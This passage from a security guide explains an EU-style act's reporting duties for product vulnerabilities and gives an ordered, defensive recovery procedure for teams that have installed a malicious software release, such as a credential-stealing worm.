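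A manufacturer now has to report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security. An incident is severe if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems, so a poisoned release would count. The manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within a month for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The reporting duty also covers products already on sale.

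From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to check the third-party components they use, supply security updates for a stated period, and keep a machine-readable list of components. The list only has to include direct dependencies, so it could leave out a package such as LiteLLM if the product uses it only through another package. Manufacturers don't have to give customers the list, so a buyer who wants a complete one should require it in the contract.

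The Act doesn't apply to open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and it places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects. It covers remote services that a product needs in order to work, but generally not services that customers use only through a website. Many hosted agent platforms will therefore fall outside it, but it may cover the agent software they ask customers to install.

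### Recovering from a malicious release

Recovery has an order because each step can undo another. New passwords typed into an infected machine are stolen again, and revoking a token too early can set off destructive malware. The Tensorlake worm contained such a trap, and Security Boulevard (2026) reports similar behaviour in the TanStack malware. A team that has installed a malicious release should take these steps:

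1. Switch off the affected machine, or suspend it if it is virtual. Malware that is watching a token might treat a lost network connection as a revoked token, so unplugging the cable is riskier than cutting the power. Switching off loses evidence in memory, which suspending a virtual machine preserves. If the machine has to keep running, find and remove the watching program before revoking anything.
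2. If the team publishes software itself, disable its release workflow and the registry's permission for that workflow to publish. In August the attacker published five more versions, beginning 45 seconds after the first public report. The maintainer corrected the workflow about two and a half hours after that report.
3. Get a clean machine, either a spare one or one rebuilt from a trusted image. A spare is faster, and speed matters because attackers use stolen credentials within hours.
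4. From the clean machine, revoke every credential that the malware could have reached, starting with those that can publish software or change code. This includes tokens and login sessions as well as passwords, because a changed password often leaves existing tokens working. The list will be long. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (2026) reports that a recent version of the worm searches 469 places for credentials, up from 189, including the settings of AI tools.
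5. Confirm with each issuing service that the old credentials no longer work. GitHub added a way in June for companies to revoke all of one user's credentials at once.
6. Delete the malicious version from caches and internal mirrors, and discard anything built on an affected machine. Check the agent configuration files in every repository the machine could change.
7. Rebuild the affected machines from trusted images, install a version known to be clean, and only then give them new credentials.
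8. Search the logs for anything the attacker did before the revocation, such as new accounts, new tokens, changed workflows or published packages. A credential that the attacker created will survive all the earlier steps.

Before an attack, a team needs a current inventory of which machines hold which credentials, a spare machine, and written instructions for revoking each type of token. It should practise revoking the tokens on one machine, because some services take hours to cancel a token and others require an administrator who can't be reached at the weekend.
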